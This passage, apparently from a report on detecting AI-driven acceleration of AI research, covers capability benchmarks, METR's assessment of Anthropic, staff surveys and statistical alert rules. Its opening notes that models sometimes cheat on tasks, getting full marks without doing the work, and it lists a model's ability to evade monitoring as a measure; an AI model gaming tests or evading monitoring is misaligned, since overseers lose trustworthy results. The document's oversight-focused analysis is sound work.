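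Cheating creates the opposite error, because a model may get full marks without doing the task. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, and several people check them before it publishes a result. If the reviewers disqualify many successes, the raw scores are probably too high.

### Checkable work and the judgement bottleneck

Most capability tests measure work that a computer can check. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, says that METR chose software tasks because they are relevant to the risks it worries about, AI developers concentrate on them, and they are easier to score automatically. But if people's judgement limits the pace of research, a model can do very well on such a test without speeding research up much.

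This failure appears as a widening gap between test scores and results on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those measured on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may arise because company staff know their own code and so need less time than METR's contractors. A company could allow for a constant gap when setting its alert level. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make a fixed alert level go off earlier and earlier relative to the real change.

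Kwa and colleagues looked for a similar effect by rating their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Their tasks averaged 3.2 of the 16 and never had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Success rates still rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which is a reason to think tests of checkable work can give useful warning. This may not hold for work as messy as real research. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

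A company can avoid the slow feedback by testing models on past decisions whose results it already knows. It could show a model 200 pairs of past experiments, with only the information researchers had at the time, and ask which experiment in each pair turned out better. Guessing would give about 100 correct answers. If the company's researchers get 130 and successive models get 102, 113 and 127 (invented figures), the models are approaching human judgement on at least this kind of choice. The pairs have to come from unpublished work, because published results may be in the model's training data. The test also leaves out ideas the company never tried, so it doesn't measure how well a model finds new ones.

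### Kaplan's case against relying on loss

Pachocki's proposal for common limits on AI development would avoid some of these problems because it uses pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on a list of tasks that models can exhaust. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it misses everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan that show how much loss can miss. A lower loss is better, and the last column is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

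| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

Kaplan has two other objections to such a limit. Companies could change the figure by adjusting how they train a model or format the evaluation, and they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan proposes combining several measures instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others.

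This is a good argument against using loss alone, but a capability index depends on the quality of the benchmarks it combines and can saturate along with them. Epoch's November results also show that even the models with the highest scores can fall short on real work. Loss is useful for early warning because a company can measure it during pretraining, before a model can do any useful tasks. A sudden improvement in loss would be a good reason to run the other tests sooner.

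### Testing before internal use begins

A company gets the most warning by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that it saves during training. It could run the first tests at the end of pretraining and repeat them about every two weeks during reinforcement learning, when abilities that loss doesn't measure develop. METR's full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so a small, fixed selection of tasks is more practical for most checkpoints. The company could then run the full set whenever the results jump. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, which is barely enough time for one full evaluation and leaves no time to act on the result.

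Testers should give each checkpoint the same tools researchers would give the finished model. A high score is immediate evidence of capability, but even with those tools, a low score is weak reassurance because the model will probably improve before training ends.

The test also needs some tasks far beyond what current models can do. If the longest tasks are eight times as long as the current time horizon, the horizon will take three doublings to reach them, or about 11 months at the current pace. With a horizon of one working week, the longest tasks would need to be about two months long. A company doesn't have to pay people to do these from scratch, because it can use its own finished projects and its records of how long they took. It should keep those results separate from METR's, since its researchers knew the work well and would have needed much less time than contractors.

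Finally, a company should not rely on a saturated test, because a test that can no longer register improvement may mislead it as badly as the faulty level reading misled the workers at Texas City. One rule is to compare the alert level with the upper end of the uncertainty range rather than with the central estimate. If the alert level were 40 hours, for example, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours would be well below it, but the upper end of its range was 66 hours, so the test could not rule out that the model had already passed the alert level. In that case, the company should record that it has no usable reading and act as if the alert had gone off until another measurement shows otherwise. Because replacement tasks take months to prepare, it should start on them while models still fail most of the longest tasks.

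## Checking whether research is speeding up

A company can automate much of its research without making faster progress, and its progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to automation. Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of forecasts of explosive progress, made this point in September about Anthropic's ratings of its own automation. Delegating tasks is different from automating them, and automating tasks is different from automating a whole process or making faster progress. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both define a threshold partly by how fast progress has become, a company has to measure how fast its research is progressing as well as its unaided share.

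### The limit set by the remaining human work

Amdahl's law gives the most that a company could gain from automation. If AI takes over a share s of working time, and needs no time or supervision itself, people still spend 1 − s of the original time on the rest. The work then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

In the hypothetical month of research described earlier, agents did 640 of the 3,000 human-hours of work unaided, or 21%. People would still need 2,360 hours for the rest, so the work could go at most 1.27 times as fast. To double the pace, agents would have to do at least half the work, measured in human-hours.

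The actual gain is smaller if people have to check the results. If checking takes a quarter of the 640 hours saved, the speed-up falls to 1.19.

The unaided share also leaves out the time AI saves on work people still help with, which can matter more. In August, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its research, with at least another 64% at the "collaborates" level. The fully autonomous level was still at zero, according to Narayanan. If the 26% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time people spent on the 64% (an invented figure), the speedup would be 1 / (0.10 + 0.32), or about 2.4 times. A company could therefore double its pace while agents did only a quarter of the work alone. To notice this, it has to record how much human time the aided tasks take.

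### Limited compute, extra experiments and better ideas

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and making them faster doesn't give them more of it. Economists often describe two inputs of this kind with a Cobb-Douglas function. If working time and computing power matter equally, it is

pace of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments).

With a fixed supply of computing power, a labour speed-up of 1.27 raises the pace of research by a factor of only 1.13. Doubling the pace would take four times as much effective labour, which means automating 75% of working time instead of the 50% that would be enough if pace rose in proportion to labour.

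Cotra used this model to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers if overall capabilities are improving twice as fast. Capabilities also depend on the computing power used for training, so if that keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would make the combined gain 81-fold, so algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold. That is three years of normal progress in one, which takes nine times as much labour under the square-root model. Cotra's range is four to nine times as much labour. Because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten for a company that has kept up the faster pace for several months, but calls this very uncertain.

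A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's ratings. In August, slightly less than 10% of the work was below the "collaborates" level, so researchers could become ten times as fast only if the rest took them almost no time. But at "collaborates", people still make the choices and put the pieces together, which takes time. The ratings may not be weighted by working time, and Anthropic's models improved between August and October, which could explain some of the mismatch. The simple model may also overstate how much labour a doubling requires.

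A stricter model allows no substitution, so every piece of research needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. One commenter on the July note by Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated that if coding had originally taken half of researchers' time, even instant coding would let them produce at most twice as much useful code. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code, so either the model is too strict or much of the extra code adds little. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old and found that every standard economic model then implied researchers were more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagreed.

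These formulas also assume that researchers do the same work as before, only faster, but AI may change which experiments they run. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. The extra experiments are usually less promising. Suppose a team's ten best ideas each have a 20% chance of working and the next ten each have a 10% chance. Testing all twenty gives three improvements on average instead of two, so doubling the number of experiments speeds up progress by 50%.

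Better ideas could push the speedup past this limit. If AI helped the same team choose ten ideas that each had a 40% chance of working, the team would find four improvements instead of two, doubling its progress without automating any working time or using more computing power. The limit of 1/(1 − s) is therefore a good check on claims about time saved, but a company can't use a low unaided share to prove that its research hasn't sped up, and has to measure progress directly instead.

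### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed attempt so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to the models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

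METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduces METR's chart, in which Anthropic's progress on the index rises from about 15 points a year before October 2025 to about 29 points a year afterwards. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

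The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

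Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit Anthropic making one large jump with its Mythos model and then continuing at the old pace. The scores of later, unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more likely. A company has these scores months before outsiders do, so it can check its own pace sooner.

Most of METR's team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This judgment applies to well-specified tasks, which software or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR thought the estimate might be too high, because the speed-up might not extend to messier work or Anthropic might have understated its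 earlier progress. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes recent changes in the trend harder to measure.

METR also compared its findings with the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. The public version had said the factor was not yet 2. METR concluded that, overall, the public version understated the acceleration.

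### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

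Readers can therefore examine the index, which gives a speed-up of only 1.1 under some reasonable assumptions, but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR that the real figure was near 2. METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its restraint in criticising them is not strong evidence that they were justified.

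### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. It guessed that AI's share by then was "perhaps" 80%. Anthropic's own staff had no agreed view, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Under the square-root model, employing 50% more researchers would speed up algorithmic progress by about 22%, so a company should at least subtract the effect of hiring before it credits AI with the rest.

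METR understood that AI could not yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite its limits and wants regulators to define AI-driven self-improvement.

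The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, drew stronger conclusions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply an AI-driven factor of about 1.7. Attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 2 to AI gives a similar factor of 1.8 if the causes add, or 1.74 (2 to the power 0.8) if they multiply. By the second method, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4, even before allowing for doubt about the 80%.

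A 1.7-fold speed-up put Anthropic five months ahead of the group's 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

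They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher expected |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of its own automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these methods share some evidence and METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the forecasts. The full model's predicted date is also sensitive to when the speed-up began. If the AI-driven factor was already 1.2 in May, growth since then has been slower than in the typical run, and the predicted date moves later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not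 far below, and worries that some people are overreacting.

In August, before the group changed its mind, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. They were already closely tracking company revenue and how much AI helped programmers, but they still did not anticipate what Anthropic's internal data showed.

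### Doubts about what the index measures

Faster progress on benchmarks may not mean faster progress in research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want early warning of automated AI research, but they object that most tests for it use tasks whose results are easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

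This argument applies directly to AECI, since most of its benchmarks have clear goals and checkable answers. It weakens forecasts that extend the index to the point where no human researchers are needed. It doesn't refute METR's finding, because agents can speed up human researchers without being able to write a good paper themselves.

In the September note, Narayanan also questions whether automation leads to progress at all. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, and they release new versions somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are much better off. In science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone relies on similar models and ideas become more alike. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the work between tasks, which is essential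 but hard to specify.

METR's findings are some evidence against the first part of this argument, since Anthropic's models did start improving faster as it automated more of its work. The warning about similar ideas is harder to test because, as Narayanan notes, true progress is often clear only in retrospect. A company running out of original ideas might still see its benchmark scores rise for a while.

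It is also unclear what caused Anthropic's speed-up. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, around when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On those three measures, reasoning models made an initial jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Companies had changed their training methods and begun using more computing power to run models, so an acceleration of this size can happen without AI doing the research. A similar change in method could explain part of Anthropic's speed-up. METR considered such alternatives, but outsiders can't see much of the evidence it used to choose between them.

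### Asking the staff

A survey takes only a few days, much less time than waiting for a trend, and it can cover work that no benchmark tests. In October, Anthropic's staff voted by emoji in informal polls that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This is close to the tenfold labour speed-up that Cotra estimates is needed to double progress, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure would also require researchers to do everything ten times as fast, including reading and thinking, and emoji votes are weak evidence of that.

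Anthropic had given a survey much more weight in February, when most of its tests were saturated and it needed to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. It asked 16 employees whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey:

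- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero.
- The survey began by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to rule the capability in or out. The table with the crucial question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged staff to understate what the model could do.
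- Five people at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their views, but not the people whose answers implied low risk.
- Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Some of the five may have misunderstood the threshold, as Anthropic said. But following up on just the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring. A fair procedure would also include follow-ups with a random sample of the people who gave low answers.

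The sample was small too. Five of the 16 people (31%) gave the higher answers, and if the 16 were a random sample, the share among a larger staff could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 59%. METR also doubted that people could judge the limits of a model they had barely used.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating an important field. The evidence from use would not have been available before the model's release, when an early warning is most useful. METR added that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction.

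To improve such surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either a "very unlikely" option below 1% or letting participants choose any percentage. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research. In its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, because they are cheap to run but people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. Companies should do the same, since staff may make eight charts in the time one used to take but need only two of them.

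### Comparing work with and without AI

A 2025 trial gave METR reason to distrust people's estimates. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but tasks had taken them 19% longer when they could use it.

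Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is poor evidence about researchers today. When METR tried to repeat it, its main difficulty was finding developers willing to work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to take part for this reason, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. Suppose half of all developers work three times as fast with AI and half work 1.2 times as fast (invented figures). If everyone in the first group refuses, the trial measures a speed-up of only 1.2 times.

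METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. It could not reliably measure the time developers spent on a task when they had several agents working at once. METR judged the new data unreliable, but after talking to participants, it thought developers were probably getting a bigger speedup from AI than a year earlier.

An AI company could avoid the first problem by comparing its new model with its previous one, so that nobody has to give up AI. It could randomly choose half of its teams to receive a new model a month before the others, and compare how long the two groups take to do similar work. The teams with the new model would have to keep the code and results they produce with it from the other teams during that month, or the comparison would understate the gain. If three successive models each made teams 1.2 times as fast, together they would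 make teams about 1.7 times as fast (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2). Such a trial measures only how fast teams work, so the company would still need evidence of whether its models are improving faster.

### How soon each measure can confirm an onset

For a capability index, the delay depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose a company scores one new model or checkpoint every month and each score has a typical error of σ points. With n scores, the standard error of the monthly rate of improvement is

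σ × √(12 / (n(n² − 1))).

AECI's rate rose from about 15 to 29 points a year, an increase of 1.17 points a month. If σ is 3 points (an invented figure), seven scores give a standard error of 0.57 points a month, so the increase is just over twice the standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. If the rate had risen by a factor of only 1.3, the company would need fifteen scores to confirm it. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the old rate as known exactly and assumes that errors in different scores are unrelated.

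The real acceleration took even longer to confirm. METR dates its start to October 2025 but published its estimate 13 months after that date. A company that needed six months to respond would have been far too late if it had waited for the estimate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, still thought it was too early to tell in May 2026. Todd also showed how a combined trend can mislead. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined revenue would grow faster and faster as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth rate increased.

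The delays in the table are rough estimates for a company that has already set up each measurement.

| Measure | Time until a useful result | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | About two weeks | People misjudge how much AI helps them | Trigger closer measurement |
| Human time saved, by activity | About a month | Leaves out the effect of better ideas | Trigger preparation |
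| Trial with staggered access to a new model | One to two months | Covers only the gain over the previous model | Trigger preparation |
| Trend in a capability index | Seven months for a doubling, longer for less | Covers mostly checkable tasks | Confirm |
| Outside assessment | Three months or more from the start | Depends on the company's access and redactions | Confirm |

A single high score on the index can still trigger action. If a new checkpoint scores nine points above the old trend and the typical error is three points, the company has good reason to run its other tests immediately, even though it can't yet tell whether the rise is a one-time jump or a lasting change.

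The slower measures take just as long to show that an alert was false. If the human time saved rises sharply in March and the index still looks normal in May, the index has only two or three new scores, which are too few to reveal even a doubling. The company should continue preparing until it has enough scores to detect the acceleration it is worried about. It should not stop because of a reassuring survey either, because researchers can misjudge their own speed and the wording can push them towards a low answer.

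## Setting alert levels between false alarms and missed onsets

Every indicator of automation is noisy, so a company can't choose an alert level that is always right. A five-point jump in the unaided share might reflect better agents or just easier tasks. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists medicine, manufacturing and the military among the fields that face the same problem. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022) describes it for algorithms that select airline passengers for extra screening. However accurate the algorithm, the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap, so any cut-off trades false alarms against missed threats.

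### The cost rule

Here, an onset is the start of an approach to the threshold. A false alarm leads the company to spend resources on a response it did not need, while a missed onset delays the safeguards and allows extra harm.

If p is the chance that an onset has begun, waiting costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and acting costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Acting is therefore cheaper when

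p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

The left-hand side is the odds of onset. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act once the odds exceed 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%, even if it thinks an onset is unlikely.

*Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers* gives an equivalent rule that separates the new reading from what the company believed beforehand:

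likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × prior odds against onset.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a reading is during an onset than in an ordinary month. Suppose the chance of onset is 3% in any month. (Rates and costs in this section are invented unless a source is named.) The prior odds against onset are 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. With a cost ratio of 1 to 20, the company should act on any reading at least 1.6 (32/20) times as common during an onset as in an ordinary month.

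The next table applies this to 1,000 months, 30 of which contain an onset. The readings follow a bell curve, centred 2.9 standard deviations higher in months with an onset. Losses are measured relative to one false alarm, which counts as 1.

| Alert level (standard deviations above normal) | False alarms | Missed onsets | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
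| 1.00 | 154 | 0.8 | 170 | 235 |
| 1.64 | 49 | 3.0 | 109 | 347 |
| 2.00 | 22 | 5.3 | 128 | 554 |
| 2.50 | 6 | 10.1 | 207 | 1,011 |

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* recommends the same calculation for medical tests, multiplying the harm of each outcome by how often it occurs and choosing the cut-off with the lowest total. Of these four levels, 1.64 has the lowest total if the harm of a miss is set at 20, and 1.00 has the lowest if it is set at 100. The right alert level therefore depends on how harmful a miss is, as well as on the data.

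### Why most alerts can be false

An alert level of 1.64 catches 90% of onsets and gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months. Most of its alerts are still false because onsets are rare. In 10,000 months there would be 300 onsets, and the indicator would catch 270 of them. The other 9,700 months would produce 485 false alarms, so only 270 of the 755 alerts, or 36%, would be true.

The share of true alerts is low because onsets are rare. With the same indicator, 67% of alerts would be true if the monthly chance of onset were 10%, but only 15% if it were 1%. A company should lower its alert level when other evidence suggests that an onset has become more likely, such as forecasters moving their dates forward as sharply as the AI Futures Project did in November.

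An alert that is true 36% of the time is still well worth acting on. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, ignoring an alert is worse than acting on it once the odds that it is true exceed 1 to 20. This alert's odds are 0.56 to 1, about 11 times that threshold. The company could reasonably ignore it only if a miss were less than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

The rule also applies to months without an alert. Of the 9,245 such months, 30 would contain an onset that the indicator missed, which gives odds of about 1 to 307. If a miss does more than 307 times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should respond every month whatever the indicator shows, which means keeping the safeguard in place permanently. This is probably the right policy for precautions that are easy to maintain and protect against very large harms. Alert levels would then govern the responses that are too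 burdensome to keep up all the time.

### Two votes out of three

Industrial plants have a well-tested way of reducing both errors at once. In many automatic shutdown systems, three sensors measure the same pressure or temperature, and the system stops the plant when at least two read too high. One faulty sensor then can't cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

An AI company could do something similar with three indicators. If each one gives an alert with probability q, and their errors are independent, at least two give an alert with probability

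3q²(1 − q) + q³.

The formula gives 97% during an onset, when q is 0.9, and 0.7% in an ordinary month, when q is 0.05. The last column below again counts a miss as 20 false alarms.

| Rule for raising an alert | Onsets caught | Ordinary months with a false alarm | Alerts that are true | Cost per 1,000 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single indicator | 90% | 5% | 36% | 109 |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 14% | 18% | 139 |
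| Two of three | 97% | 0.7% | 81% | 24 |
| All three | 73% | 0.01% | 99% | 163 |

Acting when at least two of the three indicators trigger does better on every measure than relying on a single indicator. Acting when any of the three triggers catches slightly more onsets, but with these rates it would be the better rule only if a miss were more than about 160 times as bad as a false alarm.

An AI company's indicators change at different times, unlike a refinery's three sensors, which should all respond to high pressure at the same moment. If scores on research tasks rise six months before spending on agents does, a rule that waits for both loses six months of warning. Voting works best among indicators that should change at about the same time. An early indicator is more useful on its own, as a trigger for a response that takes little effort or money.

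### Indicators that fail together

The figures for voting depend heavily on the indicators being independent, which is hard to achieve. Suppose a company's three indicators are the hours its agents run, the tokens they use and the number of experiments they start, all taken from the same session logs. If a software update makes the logs record some sessions twice, all three rise and the vote is unanimous. If researchers move to a new tool that doesn't write to the logs, all three miss the work done there.

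Engineers call these common-cause failures. Suppose each indicator still catches 90% of onsets and gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months, but some errors have a cause that affects all three indicators at once.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Onsets caught by two of three | Ordinary months with a false alarm | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.7% | 81% |
| One-fifth | 96% | 1.5% | 67% |
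| Half | 94% | 2.7% | 52% |
| All | 90% | 5% | 36% |

Voting increases the share of alerts that are true, but this benefit shrinks faster than the fraction of independent errors. The gain is almost a third smaller when a fifth of errors have a common cause, and nearly two-thirds smaller when half do.

A company can reduce the overlap between indicators by choosing them from different sources, such as a capability test on a new checkpoint, an audit in which people examine a sample of finished tasks, and the forms managers fill in when they approve a training run. The test and the audit would still share a weakness if the same AI model graded both.

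Only the indicators' errors need to be independent, since all the indicators should rise together during a real onset. A company can look for shared errors by comparing its indicators over a period when it has good reason to think no onset was under way. It would take decades to see enough joint false alarms, so it is better to count smaller coincidences. If two indicators are unrelated, both should be in their own top quarter in about one week in 16, or three weeks out of 48. If both are there in nine weeks out of 48, they probably share a source of error.

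### Adding up small changes

The analysis so far has treated each month separately. But an onset that an indicator misses in March may still be under way in April, and several readings slightly above normal can together be good evidence even if none is striking. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds up these small excesses.

NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the formula for detecting an increase:

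Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k).

Here xᵢ is the latest reading, μ is the normal value, and S is a running total that starts at zero. For each new reading, the company subtracts μ and a small allowance, k, and adds the result to S. If S falls below zero, the company resets it to zero. The company raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h.

The allowance keeps ordinary noise from building up. Without the reset, a long run of low readings could hide a later rise. As a rule of thumb, the allowance k is half the size of the change the company wants to detect, and the alert threshold h is around four or five standard deviations.

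*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through an example using simulated data, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The true average is 1.3 standard deviations higher from the eighth reading on.

| Reading | Standard deviations above normal | After subtracting the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.99 |
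| 10 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.91 |

The total passed 5 at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the change. No single reading was three standard deviations above normal, so a company that looked only for extreme values would have missed the change. With a limit of 4, the alarm would have come two readings sooner.

### How long the test takes

A lower limit gives faster alarms but more false ones. The table shows the averages for a change of one standard deviation, with k at 0.5. The figures for limits of 4 and 5 come from NIST, and those for 2 and 3 come from the documentation for the statistical software SAS.

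| Limit (h) | Readings until a false alarm | Readings to detect the change | On monthly data | On weekly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.5 | False alarm every 3 years, delay of 4.5 months | False alarm every 9 months, delay of 4.5 weeks |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | Every 10 years, 6.4 months | Every 2 years, 6.4 weeks |
| 4 | 336 | 8.4 | Every 28 years, 8.4 months | Every 6 years, 8.4 weeks |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 | Every 78 years, 10.4 months | Every 18 years, 10.4 weeks |

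The test counts readings, so the delay in calendar time depends on how often the company measures. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of such methods, notes that a delay of 60 readings is two months on daily data but one second if a sensor takes 60 readings a second. With a limit of 4, a company that measures monthly would wait more than eight months on average, longer than the six months it may need for its whole response. Weekly readings would cut the wait to about eight weeks.

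That comparison assumes a weekly reading is as precise as a monthly one, which often won't be true. If the company splits each month's tasks into four weekly samples, the noise in each reading doubles, so a change of one standard deviation becomes half a standard deviation. In NIST's figures, the average delay for a change of that size is 26.6 readings, or about six months. To get the full benefit of measuring weekly, the company has to collect more data, for instance by auditing as many tasks each week as it used to audit in a month.

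The usual limits of 4 and 5 come from manufacturing, where a process may run normally for years. They look too high for a company that thinks an onset has a 3% chance of starting each month. On monthly data, lowering the limit from 4 to 2 would let the company detect an onset almost four months sooner. The average wait for an onset at that rate is 33 months, so the company would expect slightly less than one false alarm before it. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the earlier detection is worth that risk. SAS describes a formal version of this calculation, called economic design, which chooses the settings with the lowest long-run average cost.

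A simpler rule, which raises an alarm when one reading is more than three standard deviations from normal, detects large changes slightly faster than CUSUM. It takes 2.0 readings on average to detect a change of three standard deviations, compared with 2.2 for CUSUM with a limit of 4. But it takes 44 readings on average to detect a change of one standard deviation. A company can run both tests, and according to the textbook chapter, many manufacturers do. The simpler rule would be useful if a new model suddenly raised the unaided share.

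The chapter also describes a "head start", in which the running total begins at half the limit instead of zero. In a version of the test that looks for both rises and falls, with a limit of 5, this cuts the average delay from 10.4 readings to 6.35, and the average time to a false alarm only from 465 readings to 430. A company could use a head start when it first gives staff a new frontier model, since a change is more likely then. Using one every few weeks, though, would cause many more false alarms than these figures indicate.

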